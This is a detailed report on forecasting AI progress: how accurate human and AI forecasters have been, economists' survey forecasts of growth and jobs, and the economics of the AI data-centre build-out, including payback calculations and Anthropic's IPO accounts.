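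Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than two simple rules, one that assumes no change and one that extends the current trend. Many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which favoured both rules. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't beat the trend rule. Accuracy on the resolved questions was unrelated to views about long-term risks, so the tournament gives no basis for deciding whose forecasts for later decades deserve the most trust.

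Forecasters have underestimated AI progress for several years. A single year of fast progress could surprise a well-calibrated forecaster on many questions at once, but actual forecasters had the chance to raise their estimates after each surprise and still underestimated progress the next time. Alexander calls AI a forecasting anomaly for this reason, though he reports that some experts doubt there is anything to explain. Earlier forecasts look more accurate. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the 2016 survey of AI researchers with progress up to ChatGPT and judged its predictions of particular milestones "just right" overall. The tendency to underestimate AI progress is therefore recent, and it could end if progress slows.

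Many forecasters are also overconfident. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the answers to questions about AI's future. In *Forecasting AI 2025 Update*, he found that at most half of the ranges for a question about programming contests could be right, whatever happens, because too many of them don't overlap. He saw the same overconfidence on every question. Readers should therefore widen most individual forecasters' ranges, whether those forecasters expect fast or slow progress.

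### AI systems as forecasters

AI has become good at forecasting sooner than forecasters expected. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters on questions about the near future. In a LEAP survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score by 2028, the median expert by 2030, and the median member of the public by 2033.

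Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected when the institute called superforecasters the most bullish group. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that many gave early dates because they thought the test favoured AI. Many questions concern weather, sport or finance, where quick access to data helps more than judgement. The institute also tests new systems every two weeks, so one might eventually win by luck. This is a fair defence of what superforecasters meant, but it doesn't make the 2028 date more accurate, because AI should beat a test sooner if the test favours it.

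By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best came from the company Cassi AI. The comparison between Cassi's system and the superforecasters had a p-value of 0.41, so the data are consistent with equal accuracy but also with a modest advantage for either side. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets, on which Good Judgment had reported a large human lead in February.

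Good Judgment replied with *Not So Fast*, which makes three main objections. First, the superforecasters' answers date from a single round in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment that grows less reliable with time. Second, the superforecasters worked largely alone, although teams that discuss and update their forecasts do better. Third, an AI given market prices may just repeat them. In an earlier test, the forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

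The first two objections are strong, and the institute concedes the first. Copying could explain only part of the results, because the other half of the test uses data series instead of market questions, and AI systems matched superforecasters there in May.

Metaculus avoids the problem of old answers by having professional forecasters and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season. The professionals won by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. *FutureEval Spring Results* puts their lead in spring 2026 at 1.25 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a human lead of 4.9 to an AI lead of 2.4. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a lead of 0.26 points, which is far too small to distinguish from chance. The comparison used a team of the ten best AI systems. A team of all 274 lost by 12 points, and four humans still beat every individual system.

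One of Metaculus's own AI systems came 37th of 551 in the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, an open competition, and 33rd of 1,130 in spring 2026, according to *AI Forecasting in 2026*. Specialised systems have done much better, holding five of the top ten places, including first, in August 2026 (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). A year earlier, de Neufville had written that AI couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He now works with a company that builds AI forecasters, but readers can check the rankings on the public leaderboard.

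AI's near-parity on general questions may not extend to forecasting its own progress. Alexander includes AI forecasters among those who underestimated it, and they shared in the 5% forecast for a Millennium Prize Problem. They learned from the same record as people, and the methods that work on elections and interest rates include the caution that failed on AI. They may also be weaker at conditional forecasts, such as what would follow from rapid progress by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute found this weakness about a year ago, and Alexander reports that the institute is preparing a new test.

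### Where forecasters were right

Cotra's ten predictions for 2026 were better calibrated than she suggests. She estimates that AI is reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she predicted. But she gave five easier tasks about an 80% chance each and five harder ones about 20%, so she should have expected AI to achieve four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by the end of the year. By mid-August, it had achieved or probably achieved three of the easier tasks. It had also achieved one of the harder ones, a publishable mathematics result, at least in spirit. If AI achieves one or two more by December, her forecasts will have been about right overall, even though she badly underestimated mathematics.

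AI Digest's respondents correctly thought it more likely than not that OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for cybersecurity and for models acting autonomously. They gave only a 30% chance to a higher rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, but OpenAI raised that rating too. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

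Forecasts of adoption have been more accurate than those for mathematics. Most LEAP panellists expected AI to assist with about 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Todd also notes that most forecasters, himself included, expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. Economic output did not jump along with the mathematics proofs of 2026, so a correct forecast of the proofs could still have led to a wrong forecast of the economy.

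## What do economists expect capability gains to do to the economy?

Economists expect AI to become much more capable by 2030 and the US economy to grow at close to its usual pace. The median economist forecasts growth of 2.5% a year, and only 3.3% if AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. These figures come from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper by economists and staff of the Forecasting Research Institute. Respondents answered between October 2025 and February 2026, before most of this year's advances.

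### Who answered, and what they had to assume

The final sample had 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and experts earned $100 an hour. Only about 3% of the 4,866 experts Karger and colleagues contacted finished it. Just two of the 69 economists came from the list of well-known names, such as Nobel laureates, and only 35% were based in North America, although the questions were about the US. Weighting by experience and continent moved the growth forecasts slightly closer to the historical rate and made the employment forecasts more extreme.

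The survey used slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI in 2030 that closely resemble LEAP's. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person five days, robots wash dishes as fast as people, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can. An ability counted only if the AI was as cheap and reliable as a human. Respondents could assume that regulation or social norms would delay the use of AI.

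The average economist gave the slow scenario 39%, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Superforecasters were more cautious, giving 45% to slow and 13% to rapid. As in LEAP, respondents predicted which scenario a panel of experts would pick, so these numbers aren't quite probabilities of the scenarios.

Each person then forecast the economy, first taking everything into account and then assuming each scenario had come true.

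| Median economist's forecast | Overall | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth a year, 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| Growth in output per hour, 2030 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Growth in output per hour, 2050 | 2.5% | 2.0% | 3.0% | 4.0% |
| Unemployment, 2030 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 6% |
| Work hours that involve generative AI, 2030 | 10% | 8% | 13% | 24% |
| Workers' share of economic output, 2030 | 54% | 55% | 54% | 52% |

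### Is 2.5% growth a forecast of no effect?

The economists' forecast of 2.5% growth is close to the 2.4% average from 2021 to 2025. Eight of the nine official and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues collected were lower, at 1.9% to 2.1%. For the late 2040s, the economists again forecast 2.5%, while the two comparable forecasts are 1.3% and 1.6%. An ageing population and lower immigration are slowing growth, and the economists presumably expect AI to make up for much of that slowdown, even though their forecast is only slightly above recent growth.

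Economists also expect a modest rise in total factor productivity growth, the part of economic growth that more workers and equipment can't explain. It was about 1% a year in 2025. The median economist expects 1.2% by 2030, or 2% if AI progress is rapid. For comparison, the computer boom of the late 1990s added about 0.65 percentage points a year.

Economists expect a larger change in the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, which was 62.6% in January 2025. The median economist expects it to fall to 61% by 2030 and 58.3% by 2050, mostly because of ageing. The 2050 forecast is 55% if AI progress is rapid and 59.2% if it is slow, a difference that Karger and colleagues put at roughly 10 million workers. Unemployment rises by only a percentage point in the same forecasts, because people who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed.

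The 3.3% forecast for rapid progress is less surprising given that it averages growth over 2025 to 2029, while the scenario describes what AI can do at the end of 2030. Most of the growth it covers would therefore come before the most capable systems existed. The forecasts for 2045 to 2049 better show the effect people expect from these systems, since the economy would have had 15 years to absorb them. For that period, the median economist forecasts 3.5%, the median superforecaster 4%, and the median respondent from AI companies and policy institutes 5.3%.

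Under the economists' rapid path, an extra percentage point of annual growth makes the economy 25% larger by 2050 than in their overall forecast. Some theorists think that AI able to automate both production and research could push growth to around 30% a year, far above any group's median forecast. They reason that more output would fund more machines and research, which would raise output again.

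The economists may have good reasons for this, but they may also have been reluctant to leave the range of the historical charts shown next to each survey question, a possibility Karger and colleagues raise. The economists were also much less certain in the rapid scenario. Their pooled forecasts for the late 2040s give a one-in-ten chance of growth above 8.4%.

### Disagreeing about AI or about the economy

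Two people can expect different growth because they disagree about how capable AI will become, or because they disagree about what capable AI would do. A single forecast of growth can't show which. Conditional forecasts can, because they reveal the parts of the sum:

expected growth = p × (growth if progress is rapid) + (1 − p) × (growth if it isn't)

Here p is the chance of rapid progress. Two forecasters might both expect 2% growth without it. The first gives rapid progress a 40% chance and thinks it would bring 6% growth, so she expects 3.6% overall. The second gives it a 10% chance and thinks it would bring 4%, so he expects 2.2%, which is 1.4 percentage points lower.

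If he adopted her 40% probability of rapid AI progress but kept his own view of its economic effects, his forecast would rise by 0.6 points to 2.8%. The other 0.8 points of the gap would come from their disagreement about those effects. This split depends on which view he adopts first. If he started with her view of the economic effects, his forecast would rise by only 0.2 points, because he thinks rapid progress is so unlikely, and the other 1.2 points would come from their disagreement about AI progress. Averaging the two orders attributes 0.9 points of the gap to their disagreement about AI progress and 0.5 to their disagreement about its economic effects.

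The real economists are very different from this pair. The middle half of them put the chance of rapid progress between 6.7% and 20%, a roughly threefold range. But they think rapid progress would add only about one percentage point to growth, so a 13-point difference in that chance changes expected growth by about 0.13 points. The middle half of their forecasts for growth given rapid progress run from 2.9% to 4.5%, a range of 1.6 points.

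Karger and colleagues split the variance of economists' forecasts into its sources, using the law of total variance as LEAP does. For growth up to 2030, about 84% of the variance is each economist's own uncertainty. Disagreement about a given scenario's effects accounts for 16.1%, and disagreement about which scenario will happen accounts for 0.3%. So about 98% of the disagreement between economists is about effects. For the share of adults in the labour force in 2050, disagreement about effects accounts for 40% of the variance, and disagreement about scenarios for 0.2%.

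This contradicts the economist Tom Cunningham, who argued in 2025 that people who disagree about AI's economic impact mostly disagree about how capable AI will be. Karger and colleagues concede that each of their scenarios bundles coding, research and robotics, so two economists who both assume "rapid" progress may be picturing different capabilities. The calculation would then count their disagreement about AI as one about economics. They think this matters little because most people who departed from the descriptions did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in mental tasks and slower progress in robotics.

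A more basic reason for caution is that disagreement about scenarios matters only if the scenarios lead to different economies, and its contribution grows with the square of the difference. If economists believed that rapid progress would add ten points to growth instead of one, the 0.3% would become 100 times as large relative to the other parts, and would overtake the 16.1% if nothing else changed. So the finding holds for people who already doubt that AI will transform the economy, but it doesn't show that economists and AI researchers would agree about AI if they discussed it.

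It also means that news about capability should barely change the economists' growth forecasts. Weighting their forecast for each of the three scenarios by the probability they gave it yields 2.5%, the same as their overall forecast. Raising the probability of the rapid scenario from 14% to 50%, and reducing the other two in proportion, yields only 2.8%. LEAP's panellists, surveyed in February 2026, thought rapid progress more likely than these economists had, but their economic forecasts were nearly the same.

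### Anthropic's staff and the public

Anthropic's staff and US adults disagree much more about AI. Sacher and colleagues put mostly the same questions to both groups in a survey that Anthropic published in October 2026. According to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the report, 1,334 staff from all departments answered an internal poll between 9 and 12 August. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults between 11 and 23 August, using an online panel weighted to match the population.

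The two groups had similar views of what AI can do now but differed about the future. Among staff, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of adults. The public's figure rose to 44% when Morning Consult asked a new sample in September. On average, staff thought AI would be able to do 75% of their own work by 2030, while working adults said 28%. Staff also reported saving more time with AI, with 59% saying a task takes a quarter of the usual time or less, compared with 26% of adults who use AI at work.

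But in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment, and the relationship was about equally strong among staff and the public. Sacher and colleagues conclude that the groups share a theory of the labour market and differ only in their beliefs about AI. That supports Cunningham, at least for these two groups. However, the evidence is only a correlation between two opinions held by the same person, and a generally gloomy person might give high answers to both questions.

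Anthropic has an obvious interest here because it sells AI. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as a public company worth $1 trillion. Its staff are also self-selected, since people who expected AI to stall soon would have had less reason to apply.

The survey's growth figures need even more care. Sacher and colleagues fed each person's answers into Anthropic's own economic model, which gave growth in 2030 of 17.1% for the median staff member and 5.4% for the median adult, but respondents didn't have to say they expected such growth. When Karger and colleagues asked members of the public about growth directly, the median answer was 2.4% a year up to 2030, and 3.5% if progress is rapid. The years and samples differ slightly, but not nearly enough to explain the 5.4% figure, so much of it must come from the model.

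The public expects AI to help the economy but not workers. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* that more than 7,300 adults in an October poll were negative about AI overall but expected it to speed up growth.

### Why output lags behind capability

The economists' most common reason for expecting modest growth was that AI would take time to affect productivity. They pointed to electricity, cars and personal computers, which all took decades to show up in productivity figures.

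Electricity is the classic case. Factory owners first replaced the steam engine in the basement with one large electric motor, kept the belts and shafts that carried power to every floor, and gained little. The big gains came when they put a small motor on each machine and rebuilt the factory around the flow of work, which took longer than buying the technology.

Something similar is happening at Anthropic, which has gone further than most firms in arranging its work around AI. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. Employees wrote more code, closed more sales and processed more contracts, but their attention became the bottleneck. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Many now build tools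 to keep track of the agents, and hiring managers look more for judgement than for technical knowledge.

These are the company's own data about its product. If they are roughly right, employees get six hours of AI work for every human hour but do not produce anywhere near seven times as much useful work, because someone still has to decide what to do with the output. An ordinary firm would also have to pay for the agents and for the time people spend checking them, so higher output per employee might not raise profit.

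Tasks that AI can't do also hold growth back by limiting the share of the economy's costs that AI can reduce. A standard way to estimate the gain is to multiply the affected tasks' share of total costs by the percentage saved on those tasks. If AI takes over tasks that make up 10% of costs and halves their cost, the economy saves 5%. That adds half a percentage point a year to productivity growth if spread over ten years, and less than 0.2 points a year if spread over 30.

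Economists who use this method get very different answers, as Karger and colleagues show in their review of earlier work. In 2024, Daron Acemoglu estimated a gain of only 0.07 percentage points a year, because he thought most tasks exposed to AI were of little value or too hard to automate reliably. The same year, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimated 0.5 to 1.3 points, starting from the tasks GPT-4 could do with other software. Today's models can do many more tasks, so the first number in the multiplication should be higher now. The method also treats the gain as a one-off. If AI also automates research, it keeps finding new savings, so forecasts of explosive growth depend heavily on whether AI can automate research.

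Even then, the parts of the economy that AI doesn't reach would matter more and more. As software and paperwork get cheaper, people spend a larger share of their money on things like care and building work, where slow productivity growth pulls down the average for the whole economy.

Regulation can delay the use of AI even after all these problems have been solved. Regulators may bar a hospital from relying on a system's diagnosis, however accurate it is. The economists also mentioned shortages of energy, chips and data centres, which affect capability as well as use, whereas trade wars and an ageing population would reduce growth without delaying AI.

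### The evidence so far

AI has spread quickly among individuals. In May 2026, 65% of US adults had used a language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025, according to Rainie and Anderson's *Human Purpose in Peril* (2026). That share includes people who used one only for casual tasks, such as finding recipes. Generative AI assisted with only about 3.4% of work hours in 2024, and LEAP's comparable figure for the end of 2025 was 5.7%.

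Even so, the economists' adoption forecast already looks too low. If the two figures measure the same thing, the share rose by more than two points in about a year. At that pace, it would pass the median economist's 2030 forecast of 10% around the end of 2027.

Productivity growth has not picked up yet. Output per hour was growing 1.9% a year in the 2025 figures the economists saw, and their overall forecast for 2030 is 2%. So they expect the share of work hours that involve AI to triple with almost no effect on productivity growth, which is possible if people mostly use AI to save small amounts of time.

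The evidence on jobs is mixed. Karger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, which found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, but it was no larger at firms that had adopted AI, which suggests that something else may have caused it. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that most economists still see little disruption of the job market but now take seriously the possibility that it will come soon.

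### Could this time be faster?

Electricity is an imperfect comparison because factories had to be rewired and rebuilt to use it, while anyone with a computer and an internet connection can use an AI model on the day of its release. AI also improves while firms are still learning to use it. Unlike an electric motor, an AI agent can help with the work of reorganising a firm, such as rewriting its software, documenting its procedures and training its staff. If AI eventually does whole jobs without supervision, a new firm could skip the reorganisation and start with hardly any employees.

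Carnegie Endowment's *The AI Labor Debate* treats the pace of progress and the barriers to adoption as one of the two main disputes about AI and work. It places the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor among "the patient", and Dario Amodei and the economist Anton Korinek among "the alarmed". Korinek also co-wrote Anthropic's staff survey.

Anthropic's economists have published scenarios that cover most of this range. According to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), in the mildest scenario AI has about as much impact as the internet did, and the most extreme has no historical precedent. In that extreme scenario, nearly 14% of workers lose their jobs to AI and fewer than half of them find new ones (NPR, 2026). That is far outside the economists' forecasts, even for rapid progress.

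The argument for a shorter delay between capability gains and economic effects is persuasive for adoption but weaker for the other causes of delay. Individuals took up chatbots much faster than households took up electricity, but Anthropic's staff, who have the best models and strong incentives to use them, still can't check their agents' work as fast as the agents produce it. Better models would ease that bottleneck only if people trusted them enough to stop checking.

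Anthropic's economists think the next year or two could show which path the economy is on. The most informative outcome would be if AI assisted well over 10% of work hours by the end of 2027 but growth in output per hour stayed near 2%. Slow adoption could then no longer explain the delay in productivity gains, which would strengthen the case of economists who blame the reorganisation of work. If productivity growth instead rose above 3%, it would reach the level the median economist expects only after rapid AI progress, and would do so about three years early.

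## How much must AI earn to repay the investment?

Four companies will spend more than $700 billion on data centres and other long-lived assets in 2026, much of it for AI. To recover $500 billion of such spending with a 10% return, the AI industry would need very roughly $264 billion of revenue a year for five years. The true figure could be 50% higher or nearly a third lower, depending on how long the chips stay useful. AI companies' sales have grown faster than forecasters expected, but their profits are still small and irregular.

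### The size of the build-out

Capital expenditure by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta exceeded $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. This is spending on long-lasting assets, here mainly data centres, chips and power supply. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the four companies' combined plans for the full year at $720 billion to $740 billion, up from about $640 billion in January.

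Other published totals are higher because they count more. The data company FactSet's estimate of nearly $800 billion includes finance leases and customers' prepayments, according to EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026). In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) adds Oracle to the other four and expects more than $800 billion, up from about $97 billion in 2020. For the first time, that would exceed the cash the five companies earn from their operations.

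The companies have not yet given figures for their 2027 spending. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Google expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald's own guess is that the four companies will probably spend $1 trillion between them. Amazon has not given a budget for 2028, but it believes its cloud business can grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, which would nearly double that business's revenue.

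Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, an economist at Columbia Business School, has projected the whole US build-out. He estimates that a one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion, two thirds of it for computing equipment. He expects developers to complete 183 gigawatts by 2032 and another 118 gigawatts later. Investment from 2025 to 2032 would total about $10.3 trillion, an average of 3.63% of GDP a year. He gave this table's figures for earlier booms in an October podcast, as reported by 许 in *史上最大投资潮！AI基建年均达美国GDP的3.6%*.

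| US investment boom | Average share of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| AI, 2025–2032 (projected) | 3.63% |
| Railways, 1870–1890 | 2.2% |
| Interstate highways | about 1.1% |
| Internet and telecoms | about 1.1% |
| Canals | 0.66% |
| Electrification | 0.5% |

Faster economic growth would not change the ranking. Even if the economy grew by 4% a year after inflation, AI investment would still take about 3% of GDP.

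The projection is much less certain, because it assumes that developers finish what they plan. Van Nieuwerburgh put the total at $8.2 trillion in the first draft, in March. The new total also requires spending to keep rising steeply. The five big companies account for roughly $1.2 trillion over 2025 and 2026, which leaves about $9 trillion, or $1.5 trillion a year, for the next six years. That comparison is rough, because the companies also build abroad and other firms build in the US.

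The comparison with railways understates how much AI has to earn. Track can last for decades, while most AI investment goes into equipment that lasts a few years. At a 10% cost of capital, an asset has to bring in about 10 cents a year for each dollar it cost if it lasts 40 years, and about 26 cents if it lasts five.

### Who bears which risk

Cloud companies such as Amazon and Google buy chips and data centres, and AI developers such as Anthropic mostly rent them. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 but capital expenditure of only $482 million. If better chips make the current ones obsolete early, the cloud companies take most of the loss.

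Developers may have promised to pay for more computing than they can use. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) reports that by November, Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, and that it expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030. Tully examined seven of its contracts, worth $630 billion, and found that Anthropic can't cancel 70% of them by value. Other contracts are easier to end. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing, and Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* explains that the agreement runs to May 2029 but either side can end it early.

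Anthropic and OpenAI had no public credit rating when Van Nieuwerburgh wrote his March draft, so banks would not have financed such large projects on the developers' promise to pay alone. Lenders rely instead on a promise from Amazon or Microsoft, which rent chips to the developers and still owe the lenders if a developer fails.

Outside investors carry some of the risk too. Meta sold 80% of Hyperion, a large data centre project, and leases the site back. The vehicle that holds the project has about $27 billion of debt against $30 billion of assets. Meta's leases run for four years at a time, and if it doesn't renew, it has to pay under a guarantee of the property's remaining value. A 10% fall in the value of the assets would wipe out the owners' stake, and lenders would bear any further loss that Meta's guarantee didn't cover.

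Anthropic is also starting to buy some of its own chips and place them in data centres that other companies run. That should make its computing cheaper, but Anthropic will bear the loss if the chips become obsolete early.

### An illustrative payback calculation

Suppose the AI industry spends $500 billion on assets that all last five years and are worth nothing afterwards. Investors want a return of 10% a year, and the assets bring in the same amount of cash every year. To avoid counting money twice, treat the data centre owners and the AI developers as one company, so that revenue means what outside customers pay. If the assets cost K, the cost of capital is r and the assets last n years, then

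cash needed each year = K × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

With K at $500 billion, r at 10% and n at five, AI must earn about $132 billion a year. Repaying the $500 billion alone would take $100 billion a year, and the other $32 billion is the investors' return.

Revenue has to be higher than this, because the industry must also pay for electricity, staff and research. The cash margin is the share of revenue left after these running costs. At a 50% margin, the industry needs $264 billion of revenue to generate $132 billion of cash.

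| Useful life | Cash needed a year | Revenue at a 30% margin | Revenue at a 50% margin | Revenue at a 70% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $201 billion | $670 billion | $402 billion | $287 billion |
| 5 years | $132 billion | $440 billion | $264 billion | $188 billion |
| 8 years | $94 billion | $312 billion | $187 billion | $134 billion |

Chip lifetimes and margins therefore matter as much as sales. A company could hit its sales target of $264 billion and still earn only two thirds of what it needs if its chips lasted three years instead of five. A fall in the cash margin from 50% to 33% would have the same effect.

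The actual mix of assets lasts longer than five years, at least on paper. Alphabet, Google's parent company, says that servers and networking equipment made up about 65% of its recent spending on technical infrastructure and generally last six years. The rest went on data centres, which last between seven and 40 years. If $500 billion is split this way and the buildings last 20 years, the revenue needed at a 50% margin is about $190 billion. If the servers last only three years, it is about $302 billion.

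The newest chips are too new to test Alphabet's six-year estimate, but owners of existing chips are doing well at the moment. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter, at prices the company describes as much higher than those in its long-term contracts. Older chips will probably keep earning money while computing is that scarce, but they may not if supply overtakes demand.

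The calculation assumes equal annual payments, which is generous because the rent on a chip usually falls as better chips arrive. If the payments fell by 20% every year, the assets would have to bring in $188 billion in the first year instead of $132 billion.

It also covers only one round of spending. If the industry invests $500 billion every year, by the fifth year it must pay for five rounds at once, which takes about $1.3 trillion of revenue a year. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that investment will average nearly $1.3 trillion a year. Five years at that rate would require about $3.4 trillion of annual revenue, nearly a tenth of US GDP.

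AI revenue could grow this much without GDP growing by a tenth, because some of the revenue would come from foreign customers and some could come from money American firms now spend on wages and other software. But the median economist expects generative AI to assist with only 10% of US work hours in 2030. Such limited use seems unlikely to support that much revenue, so investors in the full build-out are in effect betting that adoption will be higher than economists expect.

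### Revenue forecasts and outcomes

AI companies usually report annualised revenue, or run rate, which is a recent month's sales multiplied by 12. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* calculates that Anthropic's run rate of more than $65 billion in July meant sales of about $5.4 billion a month. By the end of October, the run rate had reached about $81 billion, or $6.75 billion a month. Companies don't all define run rate the same way, and accounting rules don't cover it.

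A fast-growing company's run rate is much higher than the money it has received. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was about $33 billion. If sales continue at October's pace, full-year revenue will be about $54 billion, a third less than the run rate.

Forecasters have underestimated AI revenue as well as benchmark scores. AI Digest's respondents forecast too little revenue for 2025. Superforecasters later expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion of annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed that by July. Anthropic accounted for most of that revenue, and by October its own annualised revenue had nearly reached $90 billion.

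Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 12 times what it had been a year earlier, a rise few forecasters would predict for any company. But extrapolating the same growth from here could produce a forecast that is too high. Another 12-fold rise would take the run rate close to $1 trillion by October 2027, and growth is already slowing. Revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and by 47% in the third. *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that the third quarter was also the first to add fewer dollars than the one before, with $5.4 billion compared with $6.8 billion.

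Anthropic's own projection for 2028 is less extreme. Morningstar describes $65 billion as a third of it, which implies a total of around $195 billion.

### Valuations and funding

The LEAP panel also forecasts the valuations of AI companies and the amount of private funding they will raise. These forecasts help show how long the build-out can continue, but they do not measure earnings. Investors provide funding before they know whether they will get it back.

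A forecast of private AI funding could also prove too high in a year when AI companies raised more money than ever, because private funding excludes money raised by selling shares to the public. Anthropic raised $65 billion from private investors in May, but a count of private funding would leave out the $81.3 billion it raised in its initial public offering in November.

Valuations are forecasts of profit, and they change quickly. In late October, Tully reported that Anthropic was expected to be valued at $1.8 trillion to $2.0 trillion. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, gave a price range of $70 to $78 a share. The company sold the shares the next day at $83, above that range, but this valued it at only roughly $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026).

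If its profits never grew, Anthropic would have to make a profit of $150 billion a year to give investors a 10% annual return on $1.5 trillion. That is nearly twice its current annualised revenue. If profits grew by 5% a year forever, it would have to make $75 billion in the first year. Anyone who bought at $83 is therefore relying almost entirely on profits that Anthropic does not yet make.

### Anthropic's accounts

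Anthropic had to publish its accounts before it could sell shares to the public, and they show how far revenue is from profit.

| Period | Revenue | Operating profit or loss | Adjusted operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | nearly $4.6 billion | loss of over $8 billion | negative |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | loss of $1.7 billion | −13% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | profit of $974 million | 19% |
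| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | loss of $567 million | 15% |

In 2025, Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure alone, far more than it earned (Kanchwala, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan*). In the second quarter of 2026, it earned $2.08 for every dollar it spent on computing.

The third quarter was worse because costs rose faster than sales. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion. Anthropic blames the expensive short-term computing and a $2.0 billion charge for matching its employees' donations. The charge involved no cash, and without it Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Price cuts in new model versions and contractual discounts also cost it about $600 million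 of revenue between the two quarters.

The adjusted margin reasonably leaves out the donations, but it also leaves out the shares that Anthropic gives its staff. Those shares are a cost to the other shareholders, who then own a smaller part of the company.

Anthropic's net losses make its business look much worse than it is. The company lost $42 billion in 2025, but *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) attributes $34 billion of that to an accounting charge. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a charge for the rising value of Anthropic's convertible notes made up $72.4 billion of the $80.7 billion it lost in the first half of 2026. Holders can exchange these notes for shares, so when the company becomes more valuable, it owes them more on paper. Anthropic's operating results and cash flow better show whether it can pay its bills. In the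 same six months, its operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash.

The accounts also provide a check on the 50% cash margin in the payback calculation. In the second quarter, Anthropic's expenses other than computing were about $5.0 billion, which left 57% of its revenue for computing and profit. Its suppliers' electricity and staff costs have to come out of that 57%, so a margin of around 50% for developer and suppliers together is plausible. However, this is one good quarter at one company. OpenAI's operating margin in the first quarter was about −122% on revenue of $5.7 billion, according to a report from The Information cited in Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. The two companies may calculate their margins differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

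Anthropic expects its commitments to cost $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, or about $106 billion a year, which is more than its annualised revenue in October. To keep earning $2.08 per dollar of computing, it would need average revenue of about $220 billion a year over that period. It projects around $195 billion for 2028, which is not far below that average. It can probably afford the commitments if it reaches that projection, but it can't pay for them out of sales if revenue levels off at today's rate.

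### Revenue that AI companies earn from one another

Adding up the sales of every company in the industry overstates its income, because some of those sales are to other companies in the industry. Suppose a law firm pays Anthropic $100, and Anthropic spends $48 of it on computing from Google, roughly its ratio in the second quarter. The two companies report sales of $148, but only $100 came from outside. The payback calculation counts only money from outside, so Anthropic's $121.3 billion commitment to Google's cloud adds nothing to the total that AI earns, although it will appear in Google's revenue for years.

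These payments are often hard to subtract. Cape Fear Advisors notes that Anthropic's largest deals, with Google and Amazon, appear in those companies' filings only as part of bigger totals.

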